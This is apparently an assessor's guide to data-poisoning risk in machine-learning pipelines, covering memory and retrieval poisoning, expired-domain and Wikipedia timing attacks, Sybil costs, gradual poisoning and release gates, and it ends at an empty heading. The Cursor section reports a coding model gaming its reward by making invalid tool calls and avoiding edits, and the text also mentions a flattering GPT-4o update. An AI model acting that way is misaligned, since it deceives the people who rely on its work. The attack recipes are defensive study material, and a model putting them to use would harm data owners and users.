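There is little evidence about how Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned, although it is the usual example of a model that the public taught to misbehave. After its release in March 2016, Tay sent more than 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019), and some of them were racist or denied the Holocaust. Microsoft had built it from public data with the help of comedians. According to an archived news report in the AI Incident Database, the data from Tay's chats was for research on conversational understanding. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called the bot an experiment in "real-time machine learning".

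Microsoft's apology blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability. The company did not identify the vulnerability, as The Next Web (2016) pointed out, though it did mention filters and trials with a small group of users before launch. Some of the offensive tweets may not have required any learning, because they reportedly came from people who asked Tay to repeat what they had written (The Hacker News, *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets*, 2016).

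Later catalogues are more definite that Tay's training data was poisoned. The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, in a copy hosted by Hack Liberty, lists Tay as a poisoning case and cites Microsoft's apology. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces a similar entry from the security organisation MITRE, adds that attackers skewed Tay's dataset with a "repeat after me" command. But the passages of the apology that reporters quoted mention a vulnerability, not training data. Tay may have retrained on its conversations almost at once, as people generally assume, or it may have drawn on saved conversations or mostly echoed its users. Assessors can use Tay as a warning about opening a chatbot to the public, but it is poor evidence of how quickly a model can absorb poisoned data.

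### Retrieval stores and assistant memory

A model's behaviour can change even when its weights don't. Many applications look up relevant documents in a retrieval store and add them to the user's question before the model answers, so changing a document can change the answer to the very next question. OWASP argues that a retrieval store needs the same protection as training data because it also controls what the model does. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that planted content can persist across queries and sessions.

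Assistant memory works in much the same way, except that the assistant writes the entries. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on memory, sets out the cycle in two formulas. At the end of session *t*, the system updates its memory:

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t),

where τ_t is everything that happened in the session and U is whatever procedure the system uses to extract and save information. Before the next session, it retrieves

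c_{t+1} = ρ(M_t, x_{t+1}),

the saved material that seems relevant to the user's new request x_{t+1}. If the assistant read a hostile web page in session *t*, the page is part of τ_t and may influence every later session. Neither step retrains the model.

Companies already try to exploit this. Microsoft (2026) found "Summarize with AI" buttons with hidden instructions telling assistants to remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it first. It counted over 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. In *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026), outside documents caused assistants to save false memories about the user in up to 99.8% of attempts with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6. These rates measure only how often a false memory was saved, and a saved memory does no harm until the assistant retrieves and uses it.

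Under the definition used here, memory poisoning isn't data poisoning, because nothing enters a training set. OWASP does count it as data poisoning, so an owner's incident records may mix the two, even though they need different remedies. Deleting a bad memory can stop its effect at once, while retraining the model would leave the memory in place. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that defences against prompt injection are only partly effective against memory poisoning, and that assistants that save and retrieve more freely are more exposed.

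The assessors should therefore list retrieval stores and memories separately from the training channels. For each one, they should record who or what can write to it, which check could reject new content, whether the content affects one user or everyone, how long it stays and how to delete it. A false memory in one customer's assistant is a smaller problem than a false page in a store that serves every customer. If the owner also trains on saved conversations, those conversations belong on both lists.

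A modified marker can test these stores too. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) separates writing, retrieving and using memories, and notes that an assistant may summarise or rewrite what it saves, so a made-up word could vanish while the meaning survives. The tester can instead put a harmless false fact in a document, such as that a fictional customer wants all invoices on green paper. After the assistant has read the document, the tester looks for the fact in the saved memories, starts a new session with a question about invoices, and checks both what the assistant retrieved and what it answered.

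The marketplace's fraud classifier has neither a retrieval store nor a memory. The assessors should still write "none found" in the inventory, with the date and the settings they examined, because a later release could add either without changing the training job.

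## Measuring who can submit data and how exposed each channel is

According to the inventory, 82% of the marketplace's training records are unverified. How hard it would be for an attacker to supply such records depends on what a contributor must have before the system accepts their data, and on how many contributors one person can pretend to be.

### Ranking contributors by what they need

| What the contributor needs | Example | Usual identity check | How one person could act as many |
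|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Anonymous feedback button | None | Click again from another internet address |
| Free account | Marketplace user who reports listings | Email address | Open more accounts |
| Control of a scraped page | Forum post, personal website | Whatever the forum or domain seller asks for | Post on several sites |
| Paid account | Subscriber who rates a chatbot's answers | Payment card | Buy more subscriptions |
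| Labelling job | Marketplace moderator | Employer's hiring checks | Borrow a colleague's login |
| Contract | Supplier of the purchased feed | Signed agreement with a known company | Seldom necessary |

The table lists requirements roughly from easiest to hardest. Scraped pages are hard to place because anyone can post on a forum, but breaking into a well-defended news site takes skill. The marketplace's automatic closures belong in the free-account row because a seller only has to post a listing and wait.

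The security engineer can test the identity checks by trying to open several accounts with the same email address, then the same phone number, then the same device. An email check shows only that someone can read an inbox, and one person can have dozens. A passport check would be much stronger, but many honest users would not report a scam if they had to upload a passport to do it.

Assessors should check what each rate cap applies to. The marketplace allows each account 10 reports a day, so a person with 25 accounts can file 250. Using many fake identities like this is called a Sybil attack, and a per-account cap does little to prevent it unless new accounts are hard to get.

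Duplicate detection can catch an attacker who sends the same record repeatedly. CISA warns that near-duplicates may differ only in formatting, abbreviations or errors, and suggests fuzzy matching and clustering to find them. This advice is aimed at accidental duplicates, though, and an attacker can reword every report. Removing duplicates may also discard good evidence, because ten honest users may report the same scam. The marketplace could keep one training record per listing however many people report it, which would stop an attacker from adding the same false label many times.

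Contributors lower in the table are harder to impersonate, but each can supply far more data. If 20 moderators share the 2,600 daily decisions equally, each labels 910 records in a seven-day window, while the feed supplier provides 7,000. The assessors should also ask where the supplier gets its data. If it collects listings through a public form, the marketplace is in effect accepting data from free accounts, even though it has a contract with the supplier. CISA advises buyers to consider requiring formal certification that a supplier's systems are free from known compromised data. Certification is worth having, but it doesn't cover a compromise that the supplier hasn't noticed.

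### Cost per accepted record

The ranking is only a rough guide, so it helps to estimate what an attacker would pay for each record that reaches the training set:

cost per accepted record = price of an account ÷ (days it lasts × records a day × share accepted)

Suppose a marketplace account costs $2 on the black market and lasts five days before the marketplace closes it. It files 10 reports a day, and 80% pass the data-cleaning filters, which drop, for example, reports on listings that the seller has already deleted. (These filters don't check who sent a report or whether it is true, so user reports remain unverified.) Each account yields 5 × 10 × 0.8 = 40 accepted records, at $0.05 each.

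With 25 accounts active at a time, the attacker gets 200 accepted records a day. Five accounts close each day, and replacing them costs $10. Over the seven-day window, the attacker therefore spends $70 to add 1,400 false records, or 1% of the training data. These prices are invented, but a real cost near $70 would be alarming because a fraudster might recover it by selling one nonexistent phone.

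The formula also lets the assessors compare controls:

| Change | Cost per accepted record | Cost of 1,400 records |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.05 | $70 |
| Filters pass 40% of false reports | $0.10 | $140 |
| Cap of 5 reports a day | $0.10 | $140 |
| Marketplace closes bad accounts after one day | $0.25 | $350 |
| Sign-up check raises the account price to $20 | $0.50 | $700 |
| Marketplace holds reports for five days and discards those from accounts closed meanwhile | No records accepted | Attack fails |

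Holding the reports does the most to make poisoning harder, because every bad account is closed before its reports can enter training. It also delays the classifier's learning about new scams by five days, although moderators' decisions could still enter training the same night.

However, attackers can adapt. Suppose an account that files only two reports a day goes unnoticed for 30 days. With the five-day hold, the reports from its first 25 days get through, giving 25 × 2 × 0.8 = 40 accepted records, and the cost per accepted record is back to $0.05. But the attacker now needs 150 accounts running at once instead of 25, so the initial outlay rises from $50 to $300. If a sign-up check also raised the price of an account to $20, the outlay would be $3,000. The two controls work well together because the sign-up check makes accounts expensive even when attackers use them to file few reports.

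The assessors can measure some of these inputs. The test reports they file against their own listings give a rough acceptance rate, and the marketplace's fraud team may know what accounts sell for. Account lifetime is harder to estimate. Logs show how long the marketplace took to close the bad accounts it caught, but the ones it never caught may still be filing reports. An average from the logs is therefore likely to be too short, which makes the attack look more expensive than it is.

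### Expired domains and timed edits

Some real prices are available for attacks on scraped data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that hundreds of papers had studied the damage from poisoned training sets while assuming that an attacker could alter them. They investigated whether an outsider could get poisoned data into a training set at all, and found two ways to do it.

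The first attack exploits image datasets that, like LAION-400M, are lists of web addresses with captions. Some of the websites' domain names have since expired, and whoever buys one can put a different picture at the old address while the caption stays the same. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the list and the people who download from it see different pictures.

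At 2023 prices, an attacker could have spent less than $60 a year to control at least 0.01% of each dataset priced. For LAION-400M, with 408 million images, that is about 41,000 images at roughly 0.15 cents each. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05%, or about 204,000 images, at up to half a cent each. The price per image rises because the attacker first buys the domains that offer the most images per dollar. A single domain can host thousands of images, so having to buy domains rather than open free accounts may not be much of a barrier.

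Poisoned images only matter if somebody downloads them, so the team checked whether people were still downloading the datasets. They bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, returning a "not found" error each time. They counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They also simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, choosing images whose domains would have cost $1,000 in total. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of trials. A similar attack made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsuitable more than 90% of the time.

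The other attack, frontrunning, needs only brief control of a page. Volunteers often undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and a bad edit stays in a snapshot even after somebody has removed it from the live page. The English Wikipedia took its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, working through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An attacker could therefore predict when the process would reach article *i*:

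t_i ≈ t_0 + (t_i,prev − t_0,prev),

where t_0 is the start of the current snapshot and the bracket is how long the previous snapshot took to reach the same article. The predictions were mostly right to within about 30 minutes. About 32% of the corrections they examined took more than an hour, so a well-timed edit had a fair chance of surviving.

Combining the two, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles if nobody intervened. They acknowledge that edit limits and IP address bans would probably keep an attacker below that figure. They made no edits themselves. For 35 other languages, the median estimate was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Even the lower estimates show that a predictable collection time helps an attacker.

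Maintainers have fixed part of the problem. Six of the datasets now publish hashes, digital fingerprints that show whether an image has changed, and the most popular download tool has an option to check them. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared came without hashes. The team also told Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, about the timing problem, and Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged it. The proposed remedies were to take articles in random order or to hold each snapshot while trusted editors correct it. Holding a snapshot for a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. In May 2025 CISA still described Wikipedia's snapshots as happening at known times, although it may have been relying on the 2023 paper.

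### People who want to corrupt training data

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already poisoned a dataset through expired domains. They found one suspicious domain, which belonged to a speculator serving advertisements. Since then, people have begun to organise openly to corrupt scraped data.

Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, gives website owners links to hide in their pages. Web crawlers that follow the links collect what the project describes as an almost endless supply of poisoned data, mostly computer code with subtle errors. The project says on its website that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", according to Futurism. Five people are behind it, some of them employees of major AI companies, according to Red Hot Cyber, which cites a report in The Register.

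Poison Fountain's intent is clear, but no one has demonstrated an effect on any model. Futurism noted that nobody knew how many websites would take part or how easily AI companies could filter out the bad code. The project's supporters point to research by Anthropic and two British institutes. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (2026) reports that this research found 250 tampered documents could give a language model a backdoor. But Poison Fountain aims to make models worse in general, and the backdoor result is weak evidence that this would work.

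The wider campaign includes a Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI, with 46,000 followers by August 2026. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that its members invented a story about Donald Trump dying of rabies, and that DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated it as fact for a time. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes the case of a writer who claimed, on a web page that took 20 minutes to make, to be the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Leading chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours.

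These cases probably involved no training, despite the title of Schneier's post, because a day is very little time to retrain and release a large model. Assessors should therefore treat both as evidence about retrieval. Krytyka Polityczna's *To głupsze, niż myślisz. Tak manipuluje się twoim chatbotem* describes Cornell research on the same weakness. The research found that user-written content appeared in the answers to about half of all queries and that as few as 13 words could be enough to steer an AI agent.

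CISA suggests trusting web-crawled material only when it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker has to poison them all. This common defence is useful only if the websites are independent of one another. In the DuckDuckGo case, according to The A.V. Club's *Pranksters successfully trick DuckDuckGo's AI into telling people Trump died of rabies*, a fake news site had picked up the Reddit story, which apparently made it look corroborated.

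A developer also can't leave the checking to the platform it scrapes. Reddit told AdNews that it had caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments, but it took no action against the poisoning group because it considered the posts satire. Allowing satire may be sensible on a discussion site, where readers can see the joke, but it doesn't protect a model trained on the same posts.

How much this matters depends on the target. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that large commercial models are hard to poison because their developers filter the data. It also argues that systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies may be more attractive targets because they often use narrower datasets with fewer checks. The article gives no measurements, but the argument is plausible.

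Volunteers could attack the marketplace too. Twenty-five angry sellers, each using one genuine account, could file as many false reports as the attacker could with 25 purchased accounts. They would spend no money, and they would all pass a passport check. The marketplace would have to detect that the reports were false or coordinated, perhaps by having moderators check a random sample of reports from each group of accounts that tend to report the same sellers.

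### How many participants an attacker can control in federated learning

In federated learning, the training data stays with the participants, called clients. A server sends the current model to some of them, each client trains it on local data and returns an update, and the server combines the updates. Google uses this method to predict the next word on its Gboard phone keyboard. The server never receives the examples, so it can't check them. OWASP warns that a large network of clients gives attackers more points of entry, since some clients may be malicious.

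Researchers disagree about how many clients an attacker could control. Earlier studies of attacks assumed up to 25%. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, object that for Gboard, with about a billion installations, this would mean 250 million phones. They propose a maximum of 0.1% for attackers who only falsify the data on their devices and 0.01% for those who break into the software and alter the updates directly. For the second kind of attack, they estimate that each device would cost about $25, not counting the expense of avoiding detection and keeping up with changes to the app. At that price, 0.01% of Gboard's clients would cost about $2.5 million. They add that anyone with a network of compromised devices that large could make money more directly, for example through bank fraud.

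They then tested attacks at these levels on three standard datasets. The server took a plain average of the updates, with no defence against poisoning.

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | 0.1% of clients falsify data | 0.01% of clients alter updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

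Shejwalkar and colleagues describe plain averaging as highly robust based on these results. That description fits the results for falsified data much better than those for altered updates. Elsewhere in the paper, they call a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a working product, and two of the results in the last column are worse than that.

Their case for simple defences is stronger. When the server used an aggregation method designed to resist poisoning, attackers controlling 1% of the clients reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. One method that needs little computation, norm-bounding, shrinks any update above a set size before averaging. Limiting how much data each client may contribute also worked well against falsified data. The experiments tested only attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, so they don't show that the same defences would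 stop a backdoor.

The proposed maximums come from surveys and discussions with experts, and they suit very large systems best. In an app with 1,000 users, 0.1% is a single phone. In one with 10,000 users, an attacker could buy 100 phones for $2,500 and control about 1% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the operator has adequate protection against fake accounts, which an assessor needs to check. If one phone can register as 50 clients, the price per client falls from $25 to 50 cents.

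When the clients are organisations, such as banks or hospitals training a model together, there may be only a few dozen, so one compromised member is more than 1% of the total. Shejwalkar and colleagues found falsified data completely ineffective in this setting, even with plain averaging. They consider altered updates unlikely because the members have contracts and professionally maintained software. But a contract can't keep an intruder out of a member's computers, so the assessors should ask how each member secures the machine that sends its updates.

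## Examining how often the model is updated and what checks each release

In the marketplace example, 25 cheap accounts could add 200 false records a day to the training data. The effect of those records depends partly on how long they stay in the data and on which checks a new model must pass before release.

### What schedules and release logs show

The assessors need to find out the update interval, the training window, the delay between submission and release, and whether each training run starts from scratch or continues from the last model.

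The assessors can find the intended update interval in the job scheduler and the actual one in the release log. The marketplace's scheduler lists one run a night, but the log for the past 90 nights might show 81 ordinary releases, six failed runs and three models that an engineer released by hand. The manual releases deserve the closest look, because someone rushing to fix a fault may have skipped the checks. To check the training window, the assessors can compare the query that selects the records with the oldest and newest dates in the training manifest.

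How soon a report can affect the live model depends on when it is filed. Suppose the nightly job selects its records at 2:00 and the new model goes live at 5:00. A report filed at 1:59 can affect the live model in about three hours, while one filed at 2:01 takes about 27 hours. The assessors should record the shorter delay, because an attacker can choose when to file. They can check the logs against the times at which the marker records reached each stage.

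A model trained from scratch depends only on the records in the current window. Some teams save computing time by updating the previous model with new records instead. A poisoned record can then keep affecting the model after leaving the window, because each model is the starting point for the next. If the training job reads an earlier model file, it is probably continuing from that model. The marketplace trains from scratch.

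### The attacker's share of the training data

Let *a* be the number of the attacker's records that enter training each day and *c* the number from everyone else. Once the attack has lasted as long as the training window of *w* days, the attacker's share is

aw / (aw + cw) = a / (a + c).

With *a* = 200 and *c* = 20,000, this is 0.99%, or 1,400 of 141,400 records. The length of the window cancels out, so a 30-day window would eventually give the attacker the same share, but reaching it would take 30 days instead of seven.

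Other pipelines never discard anything. If the stock holds *N* records when the attack begins, the attacker's share after *t* days is

at / (N + (a + c)t).

With a stock of 2,000,000 records, the share after 30 days is 0.23%, or 6,000 of 2,606,000.

| Length of attack | Share of seven-day window | Share of growing stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.14% | 0.01% |
| 7 days | 0.99% | 0.07% |
| 30 days | 0.99% | 0.23% |
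| 365 days | 0.99% | 0.78% |
| 30 days, followed by 7 clean days | 0% | 0.22% |

Each night's training drops the oldest day of records from the rolling seven-day window, so no false reports remain in it seven days after the last one arrives. In a training set that keeps all past records, new data only dilutes the false reports, so somebody has to find and delete them.

The stock's protection is also temporary. As the attack continues, the original two million records make up a smaller part of the stock, and the share of false records rises towards the same 0.99%. It gets halfway after N / (a + c) days, which here is 99. The number of false records also keeps growing, whereas the window never holds more than 1,400, so the stock is worse against an attack that needs a fixed number of records rather than a fixed share. A staged poisoning test would show whether 0.99% is enough to change the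 marketplace's classifier.

Both formulas assume that training weights every record equally. If a team keeps all its data but samples recent records more heavily, the attacker's effective share will be higher than the stock formula gives.

### Nightly and weekly releases compared

If a team discovers an attack ten days after it begins, nightly releases will have left about ten models trained on the false records to investigate, compared with one or two under weekly releases. However, a team that releases nightly can deploy the repaired model the next night, while one that releases weekly may need to wait another seven days.

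On average, these effects cancel out. With nightly releases, the first poisoned model goes live after one day and the repaired one after eleven, so users have a poisoned model for ten days. With weekly releases, the first poisoned model comes out one to seven days after the attack starts. If it comes out in the first three days, another follows before the team discovers the problem, and users have poisoned models for 14 days. Otherwise they have one for seven days. The average is (3 × 14 + 4 × 7) / 7 = 10 days.

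A longer interval between releases reduces exposure only if somebody uses the extra time to check the data, or if the team can release a repair without waiting for the schedule. But it does slow down an attacker who learns by trial and error. With nightly releases, the attacker can see within a day or so whether a batch of false reports worked and then adjust the next one.

CISA calls for verification and validation each time a model takes in new data or user feedback, which the marketplace's model does every night. The Open Source Security Foundation's guide *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* recommends automated validation, numbered model versions and a way to roll back. It also warns that frequent retraining increases exposure to slow poisoning.

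### Gradual poisoning

A rolling training window drops legitimate data as quickly as poisoned data. After a week of false reports, the marketplace's training set contains no records from before the attack. An attacker can exploit this by changing the data slightly at each retraining, so that each new model learns the previous change as normal.

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested a poisoning attack on a detector that monitored traffic on a backbone network, the high-capacity links that connect smaller networks. The detector learned the usual pattern of traffic and flagged large deviations. It retrained each week on the previous week's traffic, excluding anything it had flagged. The attacker wanted to flood a victim with traffic undetected, so the attacker first sent extra traffic along the same route so that large swings there would look normal.

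When the attacker did all the preparation in one week, raising average traffic on the affected links by 10%, the detector missed 28% of floods, up from 3.67%. In the gradual version, called Boiling Frog, the attacker increased the traffic by a fixed percentage each week. At 5% a week, the detector missed 50% of floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%.

Excluding flagged traffic from the detector's training data gave little protection. When traffic grew by 1%, 2% or 5% a week, the detector rejected only about 5% of the extra traffic. At 15% a week, it rejected much more at first, but within about a month enough had got through to lower the rejection rate to the same level. When a model filters its own training data, the filter weakens as the model does. The marketplace's automatic closures create a similar problem because they let the classifier label its own training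 records.

The one-week attacks used real traffic from Abilene, an American research network, but the gradual attacks used simulated traffic. The real traffic varied so much that the detector did not work consistently from one week to the next. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that steady simulated traffic should be easier for a detector, which makes its failure more significant. The experiment still does not show how well gradual poisoning would work on a real network. Modelling normal traffic with more components did not help, as *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) had already reported. The later paper instead measured variation with medians, which a few extreme values can't move very far, and poisoning had little effect on that version of the detector.

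Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how much data a gradual attack needs. Their detector calculates the average of *n* stored examples and flags anything farther than a distance *r* from it. The attacker's best move is to place each false example just inside that boundary, in the direction of the attack they want to get past the detector. The detector accepts the example and the average shifts slightly. Let *D* be the total shift as a multiple of *r*, and *i* the number of false examples. With a fixed window,

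D = i / n.

If the detector keeps everything, each new example counts for less than the one before, and

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n), so i ≥ n(e^D − 1).

For a detector that starts with 1,000 examples, the difference soon becomes large:

| Shift in the average | False examples needed, fixed window | False examples needed, growing stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × *r* | 1,000 | about 1,700 |
| 3 × *r* | 3,000 | about 19,000 |
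| 5 × *r* | 5,000 | about 147,000 |

These figures assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. Under the same assumption, Kloft and Laskov ran the poisoning attack on real web traffic with a window of 250 requests. They used one example from each of 20 classes of attack, and never had to overwrite more than 35% of the original window to get an example accepted.

An attacker who supplies only a fraction ν of the new data does much worse, because honest examples keep pulling the average back. The two effects balance at

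D = ν / (1 − ν),

however long the attack lasts. To shift the average by half of *r*, the attacker would need to supply a third of the new data. A 0.99% share would shift it by only 0.01 × *r*. This is good news for owners of such detectors, but it doesn't carry over to the marketplace, whose classifier learns from labels. A backdoor need not shift an average at all.

The limit also depends on the detector continuing to accept honest examples. If the average moves far enough, the detector flags some of them and leaves them out of training, which weakens the pull back towards normal. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a cap on false alarms. When false alarms exceed the cap, the detector loads an earlier safe state and temporarily stops learning. With a low cap, the attacker can shift the average only slightly farther than ν / (1 − ν).

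Their analysis also suggests what happens when training continues from the last model. In one version, the detector stores only the average, and each new example replaces 1/*n* of it. After *n* honest examples, (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, or about 37%, of an earlier shift remains. After 3*n*, about 5% remains. A detector that discards its oldest examples would have dropped all the poison after *n*. Other models won't follow these percentages exactly, but the assessors shouldn't assume that poisoned records stop affecting a model once they are gone from the training data.

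Some detectors may be harder to shift with poisoned data. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) were more optimistic about neural-network detectors that retrain while in use on industrial control systems.

### Release gates

For each release gate, the assessors should find out which results block a model, who can override the block and when the gate last stopped a release. A check does not count as a gate if it only sends an email while the release goes ahead. The assessors can test a gate by submitting an obviously broken model, such as one that labels every listing genuine, to an isolated copy of the release process.

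The release gate should score each model on a fixed, trusted test set that contributors can't influence. The marketplace could have two moderators independently label 5,000 listings, then store them where the training job can't change them. Because the set stays the same, the team can compare tonight's score with one from three months ago and see a slow decline. Fraud changes over time, so the team should keep the original listings but add a dated batch each month and report its score separately.

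People can also misreport a score, by accident or on purpose. OpenSSF suggests running the evaluation in a protected computing environment that produces a tamper-proof record of the model, the test set and the result. The release system then accepts only models whose recorded score is high enough. A small company probably doesn't need this much protection, and it can't make up for gaps in the test set.

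The team runs the new model and the previous one on the same recent listings and looks at those where the verdict changed. Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about hundreds of listings. If 40 listings change from fraudulent to genuine and 30 of them belong to one seller, somebody should investigate before the release.

Gradual poisoning can get past this gate. If the gate allows accuracy to fall by 0.2 percentage points a night, accuracy could fall by 6 points in 30 nights without blocking a release. The team should therefore also compare each model with an older one, such as the signed reference model that OpenSSF recommends keeping from the development stage. Marshall and colleagues recommend measuring the training data for unusual variation every day, and the team should compare each day's data with an older baseline as well as with the previous day's.

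**Partial rollout.** The new model handles a small share of the listings while the old one handles the rest. This catches crashes and large errors well, but it can easily miss targeted poisoning. If the new model gets 5% of the listings for a day, a seller who posts 20 will on average have one go through it. Feedback may also arrive too late. A buyer might take two weeks to report that a phone never came, and the marketplace would have released another 14 models by then. The people whose reactions the team measures may also have supplied the training data. OpenAI's GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users did well in a small trial that relied partly on user ratings.

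### A timed rollback drill

Marshall and colleagues ask whether a team can return to an earlier version of its model. Most owners will say yes, and a drill shows whether they can and how long it takes. The team pretends that the release from ten days ago was the first bad one, then works through these steps on an isolated copy of the system:

1. Start the clock and find the last release before the bad one.
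2. Pause the nightly training job. Otherwise it will train on the same poisoned window and release another bad model within a day.
3. Load the old model, along with the data-preparation code from the same date.
4. Send it 100 listings for which the logs hold its original verdicts, and check that the answers match.
5. Stop the clock, and note how much of the time went on waiting for someone's approval.

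The team may find during the drill that no good model is left. If the marketplace keeps its last seven models and takes ten days to discover an attack, all seven are bad. It would need to keep at least eleven to have a good one. Gradual poisoning may go unnoticed for months, so it makes sense to also keep one model from each month for a year. However, OpenSSF warns that a release system could install an outdated model with known weaknesses. The team can reduce this risk by keeping a list of versions approved for rollback.

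A ten-day-old fraud classifier will also miss the latest scams. The team can estimate how much performance it loses by testing the old model on a recent batch of trusted listings. If the marketplace has blocked the attacker but can't identify the false records, it could run the old model for seven days, until those records drop out of the training window. This wouldn't work for a company that keeps all its old training data, because the false records would never drop out.

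### Training on live feedback at Cursor

The company behind the code editor Cursor has published unusually detailed accounts of training with very short update intervals. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. It learns by reinforcement learning (RL), in which training makes behaviour more likely if it earns a high score, or reward. In a simplified version of the scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

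0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%.

The method requires feedback on the current version of the model, so Cursor has to keep releasing new versions. In 2025, rolling out a version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

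*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes using real-time reinforcement learning to update Composer, Cursor's coding model, as often as every five hours. Each cycle turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards and adjusts the existing model. Before release, the new version must pass a set of tests without significant regressions. Cursor also compared versions on live users and found that the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, while dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

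At one release every five hours, an attack that went unnoticed for ten days could affect 48 versions. Each version builds on the last, so the effects might also persist after the poisoned data is removed. However, an attacker would need to make about four million requests a day to supply 1% of the 400 million that the suggestion model handles. If only 10,000 of those daily requests involved a particular programming library, 100 would be enough to supply 1% of that subset. Assessors should therefore calculate the attacker's share for the likely targets as well as for the whole dataset.

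Composer also learned two unwanted behaviors without any attacker. The training process originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting such requests as failures. Later, the model began to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. When monitoring showed that the model was making fewer edits, Cursor changed the reward. The first case gives assessors a reason to check which examples a pipeline discards as well as which it keeps.

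In the 2026 post, Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes this kind of cheating harder to hide, because real users want working code and will object when they don't get it. That is reasonable for honest users, but an attacker can deliberately accept a bad edit. Neither account discusses deliberate false feedback. An assessor reviewing a similar system should ask whether the live comparisons exclude accounts that the company suspects of abuse.

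## Tracing training data to its source

After rolling back a poisoned model, a team needs provenance to know which records to leave out of the next one.

### What a provenance record should hold

For one user report at the marketplace, a provenance record might look like this:

| Field | Example | Use after an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Report form on the website | Restrict the channel |
| Contributor | Account 71834 (label), account 20518 (listing) | Find everything else from those accounts |
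| Time | 3 March, 01:59 | Find what else arrived in the same burst |
| Transformations | Cleaning program 4.2 cut the text to 500 words | Check whether the pipeline caused the fault |
| Approver | None, automatic filters only | Find what else got through the same way |
| Dataset version | Seven-day windows of 3 to 9 March | Find the affected training sets |
| Models trained on it | Releases of 3 to 9 March | Find the models to withdraw |

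The contributor field needs to record both the seller's account and the account that reported the listing, because a fraudulent seller may have planted text in the listing. The approver field should contain "none" when nobody approved the record, since a blank could also mean that a program failed to save the name.

These fields may be stored in different systems. Customer service might keep the report log while the data scientists keep the list of models, and the two can be matched only if each record keeps the same number throughout. The cleaning program can break the link by renumbering the records and discarding the old numbers, so the cleaning step is a good place to look for gaps.

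### What hashes, signatures and logs prove

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single character in the file changes the hash, so a hash that matches an earlier one shows that the file hasn't changed in between. The team has to store the earlier hash where an intruder can't replace it, because anyone who can replace both the file and the hash can make them match.

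A digital signature shows who vouched for the data. The signer signs the data's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. But an intruder who steals a moderator's key can make changes that carry the moderator's valid signature.

An append-only log shows the order of changes. In a common design, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, e_i),

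where e_i is the new entry and H is the hash function. Altering an old entry changes every later hash. Somebody who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the team should regularly send a copy of the latest hash to somebody outside that person's control.

Hashing, signing and logging data doesn't show that it is true. If a user files a false report, the marketplace can still hash, sign and log it correctly. CISA makes a similar point about content credentials, which are signed details of a media file's origin and edits. They help people judge whether a picture is authentic but don't establish that what it shows is true.

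The mechanisms are also useless if nobody checks them. OpenSSF notes that signing works only when someone verifies that the signature comes from an appropriate source. Assessors can test this by changing one character in an isolated copy of the training set and running the training job on it. If the job runs as usual, it isn't checking the hash.

### What the 2025 joint guidance recommends

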